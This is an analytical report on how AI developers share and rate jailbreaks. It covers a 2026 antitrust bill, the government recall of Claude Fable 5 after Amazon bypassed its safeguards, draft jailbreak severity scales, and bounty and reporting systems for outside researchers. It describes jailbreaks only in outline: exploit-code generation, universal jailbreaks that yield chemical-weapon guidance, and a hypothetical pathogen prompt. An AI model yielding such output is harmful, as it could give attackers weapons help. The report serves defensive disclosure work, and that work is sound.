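The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would extend the cybersecurity approach to AI. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsored it in the House. The bill lists six risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, the loss of human control over an AI system, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North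 Korea. Companies could share information about these risks and help each other address them. They could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the restriction's scope.

The bill covers information sharing as well as delays and similar limits, but it requires notice only for the latter, so engineers could pass on a jailbreak immediately. A summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) blurs this difference by saying that companies must give notice before "any coordinated action". An earlier version, which Latta offered as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, protected the exchange of information to coordinate strategies on delay. The July bill also protects the agreements themselves, which is a much larger concession.

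The table compares the four items under each set of rules. The entries are interpretations of the statutes and of Felstead's analysis, not court rulings.

| Item | Ordinary antitrust law | The 2015 Act | The July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Very low risk | Covered if it concerns a threat to computer systems or data | Covered if it relates to a listed risk |
| Jailbreak | Low risk | Mostly doubtful | Covered if, for example, it could give substantial help with a weapon |
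| Capability result on an unreleased model | Depends on what it reveals about the product and who receives it | Probably not covered | Covered if it relates to a listed risk and the recipient controls its use |
| Agreed delay | High risk, perhaps illegal *per se* | Not covered | Covered after written notice to the Justice Department |

To be protected under the bill, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, with any other purpose accounting for no more than an insubstantial part of the action. That would be easy to show for a bioweapons jailbreak but hard for data on mass copying, because the companies are also protecting their revenue. Copying by an American start-up would qualify only if it created one of the other listed dangers. Propaganda is not on the list, so a tip like OpenAI's about the Kenyan account would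 have no special protection, though it would hardly need any.

The part of the bill on information sharing also rules out price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information. Companies that wanted to cut off a reseller together would probably have to argue that they were limiting the "use" of their models, and notify the Justice Department first. The attorney general could ask a court to stop even a well-meant agreement if it was likely to increase the risks overall.

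Google backs the bill. John Connell, its vice president for government affairs, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the bill gives the industry "clear rules of the road". *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill. In mid-September, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) described the chances of progress on AI legislation before the end of the year as slim.

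### Privacy, trade secrets and liability

An antitrust exemption would leave other obstacles to sharing misuse intelligence, meaning what a developer learns about who is misusing its models and how. The details that best identify a returning offender, such as an email address or a payment record, are personal data under European law, so a company needs a legal ground to share them. Sharing can also spread errors. If one company mistakes a security researcher for a criminal, the researcher might lose access to several companies' models without finding out why.

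Companies can reduce this problem by sharing less. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, lists account indicators, network origins, behavioral patterns and "hashed prompts" as useful data against copying. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text. The same text always gives the same string, so two companies can discover that they received an identical prompt without showing each other what their customers wrote. But changing a single word gives a completely different string, and copiers already vary their prompts. Behavioral patterns are harder to disguise but also harder to match with certainty.

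Trade secrets mainly hinder the sharing of information about defenses and capabilities. The law protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable care to keep it, so a developer will want a contract before it explains how its filters work or what its next model can do. The Forum's agreement provides one for its six members. Outsiders have to negotiate their own, and the non-disclosure terms that companies set for independent researchers can be restrictive.

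A written warning is also evidence that the sender knew of a danger on a certain date and that the recipient knew soon afterwards. If someone later uses the jailbreak it describes to hurt people, the victims' lawyers will want to see the message. The bill would not help with such a lawsuit, because its exemption covers only antitrust law. Still, a company that knew about a danger and told nobody would look worse in court than one that had warned its competitors, so liability is a better reason to word warnings carefully than to withhold them.

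The Frontier Model Forum fears that sharing information will trigger reporting duties. Lawmakers could ease that fear by tying those duties to what happened, whether or not the company had told a competitor. A message to a competitor might still prove when the company found out, which matters if a reporting deadline runs from that moment. The bill deals with a small part of this concern. The Justice Department could use a notice of an agreed delay only to decide whether to seek an injunction, and would have to keep the notice from the public.

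### The dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of advanced AI together. He wrote that the US government should mediate "or at least enable" the discussions, and would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (which makes Grok), and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day.

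Altman did not think the companies needed to wait for a waiver before starting work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, then disclosed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. According to Kitson, Lehane compared this to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades. The analogy supports sharing information more than it supports a joint slowdown, because a regulator can ground a type of aircraft that proves dangerous, so the airlines do not have to agree among themselves to stop flying it.

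Amodei and Altman may each have been right about a different kind of cooperation. OpenAI does not need a waiver to tell Anthropic about a jailbreak, and the two companies had done much more than that in 2025. Promising each other to train their next models more slowly would be much riskier legally. Neither company has disclosed which subjects the September talks covered, so outsiders can't tell how far the talks went beyond technical safety.

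Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September, on behalf of all paying users. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would make their subscriptions less valuable, and want triple damages and an injunction. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely entirely on public statements and press reports, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

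The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They will have difficulty showing that four executives who praised the same idea had agreed to anything, since courts do not treat parallel behavior alone as a conspiracy. The claim concerns pace, not the exchange of jailbreaks or indicators. The lawsuit may still discourage such exchanges, because lawyers will not want a company to ask publicly whether something is legal if the question can become evidence against it.

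FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted more safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt by the leading firms to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. This suspicion is reasonable for a pact among the market leaders to slow down together, but much less so for a rule that lets a small developer warn Google about a jailbreak.

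In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published its antitrust experts' views on how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the developers' own incentives had failed, and another thought a standards body could handle the coordination under existing law. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" if the companies coordinated without clear rules.

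It is unclear how the experts would treat a channel for sharing jailbreaks and misuse indicators, though those who believe the existing rules can handle a slowdown would presumably accept warnings too. Several favored business review letters from the Justice Department, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies. When Felstead wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have requested one, possibly for fear that the department would decline to state its intentions and leave everyone more nervous. A request limited to technical warnings would be easier to answer than one about the pace of development, and the companies could make it without waiting for Congress.

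## The Claude Fable 5 dispute and a common scale for jailbreaks

Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, but a company can still report a finding about a competitor's model to the government. Amazon did so in June 2026, and about a day later Anthropic switched off its two newest models for all users. Both companies had signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, so they already had a private channel for sharing this kind of finding.

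### From release to recall

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 only to a few members of Project Glasswing, its program for trusted partners who use its strongest models to defend computer systems. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and met no objection.

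On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials himself, according to press reports collected by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. At least five other companies, which Axios does not name, called officials that evening or the next morning.

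Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. At 1 p.m. Washington time, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". At about 5:30 p.m. it sent a letter placing the models under export controls, which restrict which foreigners may receive sensitive technology. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. According to Nolan, the US government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

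Senior Anthropic engineers went to Washington that weekend. Over the next two weeks the company reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### What Amazon's researchers found

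According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic tested on writing the demonstration code succeeded, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

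Anthropic called the bypass minor because, by its account, Amazon's technique only got through low-risk requests that Fable 5's classifiers block as a precaution. The classifiers sort hacking-related requests into four groups. They are meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as breaking into a network to test it. They are meant to allow benign work, such as debugging. The fourth group, between these, is low-risk work, including the search for flaws that other tools can already find. The classifiers block a large share of that work too, as a "safety margin", which Anthropic had made wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

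This explanation fits the vulnerabilities better than the demonstration. When Anthropic published its full list of categories a few days later, it put developing exploits in the high-risk group and said that it blocks models from generating them automatically. A short demonstration that any current model can write is far from a finished weapon, but it doesn't clearly fall in the margin either.

Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the contents. Her opinion is the most useful outside one on record, although Anthropic chose who saw the report.

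### Three accounts of one Friday

The administration's version comes mostly from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who posted it on X the day after the shutdown. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) compares his account with Anthropic's. Amazon has said very little.

| | Anthropic | The administration | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding | A narrow bypass that gave access to routine defensive work | A way through the guardrails between Fable 5 and the hacking abilities of Mythos | No public description |
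| The request | Take both models down in 90 minutes, with no details of the threat | Fix the flaw or withdraw the model; Anthropic refused | No comment |
| How officials heard | The government "became aware" of Amazon's report | A trusted partner of both sides came forward | Governments often seek its counsel, and it keeps such talks private |

The first two accounts of the request conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic said openly that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users, so Sacks is probably right that it declined to withdraw Fable 5. It is less clear that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, after testing a new classifier that nobody could have built in 90 minutes, so by Friday afternoon the only way to meet the "fix or withdraw" demand in practice was to withdraw the model. But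 a person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had started on a fix or paused access, and accused the company of dismissing the finding as isolated.

The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the finding was. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, and said that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as one. Anthropic replied that the bypass had not unlocked the weapon. On the published evidence Anthropic has the better case, because it named the models that reproduced the results and anyone with access can try them, whereas the administration published no evidence. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's own testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Still, Amazon's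 researchers had had the public model for only about two days, so their results are better evidence of what they got out of it than of what a patient attacker would have got.

The administration may have had other reasons for the order. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though it could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House never mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. In April, outsiders had gained access to a restricted Mythos model using information from a data breach. Earlier in the year, the administration had also labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors after the company, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, refused terms that would have allowed its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Sacks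 denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. If any of these issues influenced the decision, an agreed measure of the jailbreak's severity would not have prevented the order.

Amazon is in the most unusual position, because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing while building competing models. Its only statement implies, without confirming, that the government asked for its opinion, and an unnamed source told Politico the same. Nolan found it unclear whether Amazon ran the tests at the White House's request or on its own initiative. If officials asked, Amazon could hardly have kept the result from them. If Amazon acted on its own, it went to the government about a company whose success it profits from, which at least makes commercial sabotage an unlikely motive.

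### Whether Amazon warned Anthropic

It is not publicly known whether Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before it called the officials. Anthropic's timeline starts with the government learning of Amazon's report and mentions work with Amazon only after that. On the day of the shutdown, the company wrote that the authorities had not identified specific concerns, but that it understood they had learned of a way around the safeguards. In calls with officials that day, however, its executives argued that the technique was simple and worked on other models, so someone, possibly Amazon or the officials, must have described it to them.

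The commentator mtslive's newsletter *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* refers to the example that Amazon's team "brought to Anthropic" but gives no date. The phrase could as easily describe the joint review after the shutdown, so it doesn't establish whether Amazon shared the example earlier.

It is also not known whether Amazon used the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. Neither Anthropic's post nor the press accounts of Amazon's calls mention it. The finding clearly fits the agreement's definition of a vulnerability, but members share voluntarily, so Amazon apparently would not have broken any promise by going to Washington first.

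A private warning would have given Anthropic time to reproduce the technique, compare other models and build a classifier, as it did afterwards. Coordinated disclosure normally allows weeks for this work while the flawed product stays in use. That delay is sensible for most flaws but would be reckless for one that gives the public a working cyberweapon, and Amazon may have believed it had found such a flaw. Whether Amazon was right to call the government depends almost entirely on how severe the jailbreak was, and the industry had no common way to judge that.

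### What the missing measure cost

Anthropic, Moussouris and the administration judged the same report, and their verdicts ranged from routine defensive work to a national security threat. Anthropic later wrote that developers have no agreed standard for which findings to address first and that governments have none for when to act. Without a shared standard, the party with the power to enforce its opinion made the decision.

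A developer that finds a weakness in a competitor's model can warn the competitor privately and get the flaw fixed, but it now also knows that a call to Washington might take the product off the market. There is no evidence that Amazon or the five other callers wanted that outcome. Even so, a company deciding whether to let a rival test its next model would now have to consider what the rival might do with an alarming result. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI labs from being transparent with the government.

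Anthropic has since also promised to notify government officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the safeguards it builds in response, and send them its threat intelligence reports before publication. It also promised to take part in a vulnerability clearinghouse that several agencies are setting up under an executive order of 2 June. These commitments include no comparable promise to notify other developers, only a plan to work with them on common standards.

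The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that the safeguards were sensitive enough to redirect its writer's request for recent research on jailbreaks. If the jailbreak was as trivial as Anthropic says, the company made its product worse to fix a minor problem.

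### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Amazon had just reported the kind of finding the scale is designed to measure.

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

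| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Output that existing tools or weaker models can match | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks and types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and types of attack |
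| Ease of weaponization | The effort and skill needed to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | A technique that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

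Capability gain is about skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak that took a specialist a week of careful prompting and then produced an attack that impressed professional hackers would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

The scorer begins with capability gain. If that is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but never lower. They might raise it because the model has produced something dangerous enough by itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other open findings, or because no fix is foreseeable. The last reason would apply to a weakness like the many-shot attack of 2024, which Anthropic's training could delay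 but not remove.

The rule against lowering a level matters because developers will often score jailbreaks of their own models and would rather find them minor. If the sum of the axis scores puts a jailbreak at CJS-3, a company cannot lower it to CJS-1 on the grounds that its monitoring would probably catch the attacker. But the company can still give the jailbreak low scores on the individual axes.

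Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's worked examples that few people would dispute. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A textbook example of SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, is rated CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach it.

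Amazon's finding is a harder case for the scale. On Anthropic's evidence, other models could match everything in the report, so the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0, however simple or widely usable it was. But if an official thought the exploit code gave attackers even slight help and scored the capability gain as one, the other axes would count too. A technique as simple as Anthropic described would then probably get several points for ease of weaponization. A one-point difference in capability gain could therefore move the final rating by more than one level.

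Even so, the draft would have improved the argument in June. There is no agreed test for whether a jailbreak threatens national security, but there is one for whether other available models can do the same thing, and a neutral laboratory could probably have run it over a weekend. However, Anthropic helped design the scale just after the dispute, and its first rule gives the company's own case the lowest possible score. This doesn't prove bad faith, since comparing a tool with its alternatives is a sensible way to measure risk, but it is a reason for someone else to own the scale.

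A jailbreak known only to a trusted reporter who keeps it private scores zero for discoverability, and gets the maximum score once it is public. So if Microsoft privately tells Google about a jailbreak of Gemini, the jailbreak gets a lower rating than it would if Microsoft published it, although Google has to fix the same flaw. The rating reflects the current danger fairly well, but a developer that prioritized fixes by rating would put off privately reported jailbreaks in favor of leaked ones. Companies could avoid this by also rating each jailbreak as if it were public.

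The four axes also omit how many companies' models a jailbreak works on, which matters a great deal to rival developers. The bug-bounty firm 0DIN's earlier *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10, partly on the breadth of their "model and vendor impact". In the CJS draft, breadth means the number of offensive tasks, so a jailbreak that works only on Claude could get the same rating as one that also works on GPT, Gemini and Llama. The jailbreak that works on all four is much more urgent to share, but it might even score lower if a scorer comparing Claude with "existing tools" counted the other three jailbroken models among them.

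### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses the Log4Shell software flaw to show that a jailbreak's rating depends on its date. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, was in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of Java programs use to keep logs. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text.

If someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell, the capability gain would have been large, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw at the time. Breadth would have added nothing if the technique had found only that flaw. Ease of weaponization and discoverability would have depended on the prompt. A single line already circulating online would have added a lot, while a laborious method known only to one discreet researcher would have added very little. The total might have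 understated the danger of an unknown flaw in software that much of the internet ran on, in which case reviewers could have raised the level.

If somebody jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero because every ordinary security scanner finds it too. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed.

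A rating is therefore of limited use to a competitor unless it includes a date and a list of the tools the scorer used for comparison. Anthropic's list in June included GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. A year earlier, the same output from Fable 5 might have received a much higher rating.

Because the baseline moves, a careless release by one company lowers the rating of jailbreaks of other companies' models. If three companies release models that will write a certain attack for anyone who asks, then jailbreaking a fourth company's model to write it scores zero, although the attack does as much damage as before. This is reasonable for the fourth company alone, because blocking something that attackers can get elsewhere protects nobody. Across the industry, though, ratings could fall while the danger grows. Developers could prevent that only by working together to keep the baseline low, and makers of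 freely downloadable models would have to join in.

### The Forum's scale of November 2026

The Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own scale by 10 November, when Ferreira (2026) covered it in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Like Anthropic's, it resembles the scoring system for software flaws. The clearest difference is its backers, which include OpenAI and Meta as well as the partners Anthropic had named, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI's support matters in particular because its models are among those that scorers will compare other developers' models against.

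Ferreira's headline lists capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, which match the first three axes of the July draft. Discoverability is missing, though it may have been left out only for space. If the Forum did drop it, a jailbreak would keep the same rating before and after publication, and developers would have no reason to give privately reported jailbreaks lower priority. But the rating would also miss a real difference in risk, since a prompt that thousands of people are sharing is more dangerous than one known only to a researcher.

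Rating each jailbreak that the Forum's members share would help engineers decide which to read first. The members could also agree to act on the ratings, for instance by telling each other within a day about anything rated CJS-3 or higher. But a scale for hacking would not cover jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons.

### What went wrong with software scores

Anthropic modeled its draft on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gave vendors, security teams and regulators a common language but also became notorious for misuse. Resilient Cyber approves of the four criteria as a starting point but expects the new scale to repeat some of CVSS's mistakes.

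The best-known complaint about CVSS is that it rates how bad a flaw would be if attackers used it, but not whether they do. Organizations still set repair deadlines by the score, and research that Resilient Cyber cites found that using CVSS severity alone was no better than fixing flaws at random. The cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped tying federal deadlines to CVSS, and uses a decision procedure based on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet, and whether attackers can automate the attack. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can cover the same risk as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work.

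The CJS draft has the same gap, although Anthropic says it would respond fastest to a critical jailbreak that someone is already using to cause serious damage. AI developers are better placed to fill this gap than most software makers, whose products run on other people's machines. A company that hosts its own model can search its records for a known jailbreak and count the accounts that have tried it. If competitors did the same and exchanged the totals, they would know within days whether a technique was spreading among attackers or had been used only by researchers. The totals would reveal nothing about customers or products. The misuse intelligence that companies already share could provide this evidence, but no public version of either scale uses it to rate jailbreaks.

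Resilient Cyber also objects that a score for the jailbreak alone ignores what the jailbroken model can reach. The same prompt might make a shop's chatbot say something foolish but make an agent with access to a power company's servers shut them down. The developer usually cannot see how each customer has set up the model, so customers would have to adjust the score themselves. Most never did this with CVSS, and Resilient Cyber does not expect them to do it for jailbreaks.

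Resilient Cyber would prefer a body with wider membership to run the severity scale, rather than AI developers. It compares developer control to software vendors scoring the severity of their own flaws, which some do. It favors OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks and is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8. Resilient Cyber's writer discloses having helped to found AIVSS, but the project's founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, CISA and the National Security Agency, so several parties to the June dispute are already represented. AIVSS covers much more than jailbreaks, including poisoned training data and misbehaving agents, and may be too general to settle an argument about one prompt.

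Resilient Cyber's greatest fear is that the industry will end up with several incompatible scales, as software security did before CVSS. A "high" rating from one company would then mean little to another, and officials could choose whichever scale supported what they already wanted to do. The industry is already moving in that direction, with Anthropic's draft, the Forum's proposal, AIVSS and 0DIN's score.

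Developers could still disagree over scores on a single scale. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave reports that developers dispute the severity of findings from FAR.AI, the safety non-profit he leads, even though several of them hire it to test their models before release. A developer that doubts a tester it hired is unlikely to accept a competitor's score without argument. Someone outside both companies would have to run the jailbreak against the other available models and publish the comparison. CAISI could do this for the United States, but it examined Fable 5's safeguards only in June, after the government had shut the model down.

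## Reports from outside researchers and how they reach several developers

Amazon belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and its chief executive can phone senior officials. Many people who find jailbreaks have neither advantage. They work at universities or small non-profits, or test models in their spare time, and some of their findings are serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them on four frontier models. In two of the models, combining simple techniques that anyone can look up produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request.

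### One jailbreak, four developers

Suppose a microbiologist finds a prompt that gets Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to explain how to make a virus spread more easily. She wants all four developers to fix it but knows nobody at any of them. The table lists her options, based on the companies' program pages and on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account.

| Developer | Open to anyone | By application | Top reward | Secrecy |
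|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An email address for jailbreaks | A private bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks | $25,000 | The bounty's non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covers jailbreaks even after a fix |
| OpenAI | A general form for reporting content | A private bounty for biological jailbreaks | $50,000 | The bounty's NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and messages |
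| Google | Feedback buttons inside its products | None | None | No agreement to sign |
| SpaceXAI | An email address for safety problems | None | None | No agreement to sign |

The open reporting routes are easy to use but unreliable. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried Google's feedback buttons, which let a user mark an answer as unsafe but provide no place to describe the method that produced it and no acknowledgment. Google warns on its separate form for unlawful content that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting flaws.

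Anthropic does a little better. Its public bug bounty policy of May 2026 pays only for flaws in infrastructure and code, but asks people to email jailbreaks in enough detail for staff to reproduce them. Because that address exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the private bounties has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak of this kind. But Anthropic wrote the policy's promises, including a reply within three business days and no legal action against good-faith researchers, for people who report flaws in its systems. The microbiologist can't be sure that they protect her, and she has probably broken the usage policies of all four companies by testing the prompt.

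Researchers in the private bounties can be paid and have their reports read closely. OpenAI (2026) made its biological bounty permanent on 9 July and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if OpenAI accepts them. The public Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) launched in March, leaves jailbreaks to such private programs, so a researcher who gets GPT to give advice on pathogens has to apply for the private one. The public program does accept reports of outputs that reveal the model's hidden reasoning, which people trying to copy the model want.

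### Who grades the report

The developer whose model failed decides how severe the failure was. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered its full reward for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. For a partial win, such as a prompt that produced four dangerous answers, OpenAI could choose to give a smaller award. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers in both companies' bounties cannot see the criteria used to grade them. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to grade strictly. A jailbreak that one company rates as severe may also be of little interest to another.

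Independent grading has a precedent. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, participants in a large public test of a model submitted statistical evidence of its flaws, and an independent panel settled disputes over their reports. That test had one set of rules and ran for a limited period. With a permanent panel, developers would have to accept its verdicts all year, on models they are selling.

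### Why the second company may not hear

If Anthropic accepts the microbiologist into its bounty program and confirms the jailbreak, it can fix Claude, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok will keep answering the same jailbreak until someone tells their developers.

The microbiologist may not be free to do so. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from disclosing any jailbreak outside the program without the company's express consent, and OpenAI's covers every finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unclear whether a researcher may still warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Which developers find out could therefore depend on the order in which she reports. She would presumably break no promise by emailing Anthropic and SpaceXAI before signing OpenAI's agreement, but few people would think to do this.

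Researchers who find ordinary software flaws face fewer restrictions. In its public bounty policy, Anthropic asks them to keep a flaw confidential until it confirms in writing that they can disclose it, but they may report similar flaws to other organizations. Someone who finds a flaw in Claude's login page can therefore warn OpenAI about a similar one, while someone with a biological jailbreak that works on both companies' models may need permission first. Until May, when it retired an earlier policy, Anthropic (2026) asked researchers who found software flaws to send a separate report to every affected company.

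Anthropic could pass on the warning itself. The Forum's agreement would allow but not require it to tell OpenAI and Google, and SpaceXAI is not a member.

### What the FLARE-AI survey found

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Four belonged to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three to security organizations, and the rest to incident databases, a bounty platform and the OECD, an intergovernmental body. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including staff at those three developers, Meta and the Frontier Model Forum.

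The researchers found "little evidence" that developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Eight of the 12 systems did have a process for sharing or coordination, including Anthropic's, Google's and one of OpenAI's two. But that count includes processes for sharing with governments as well as with affected companies, so a system could qualify even if its developer sent nothing to rivals.

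The finding needs some caution because the team compared forms and policies and asked for opinions, but did not trace individual reports between companies. Their method would probably have missed a confidential exchange through the Forum, whose members say they share collections of jailbreaks. Some of those jailbreaks may have come from outsiders, though neither the Forum nor its members have said so. The survey is better evidence that a researcher who reports a flaw to one company has no way to learn whether the others have heard of it.

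The survey also explains why many researchers don't tell the other developers themselves. Many did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used incompatible categories, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Researchers had repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that affected several developers. Such a report often has to go to several places, each with its own form, and a researcher who gives up after the first form leaves the other developers uninformed.

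### One report for many recipients

The team built a free, open-source tool, also called FLARE-AI, to solve this. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool does not handle that material and redirects it to the proper authorities. The answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are required, and reporters can fill in up to 30.

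The reporter then selects the affected models, and the tool suggests developers, government agencies and databases to notify. It sends the report to those the reporter chooses, through a direct software connection or the organization's official email address. Developers get the technical details, but databases receive only public information. The tool keeps no copy by default, which avoids creating a central collection of working jailbreaks that someone could steal.

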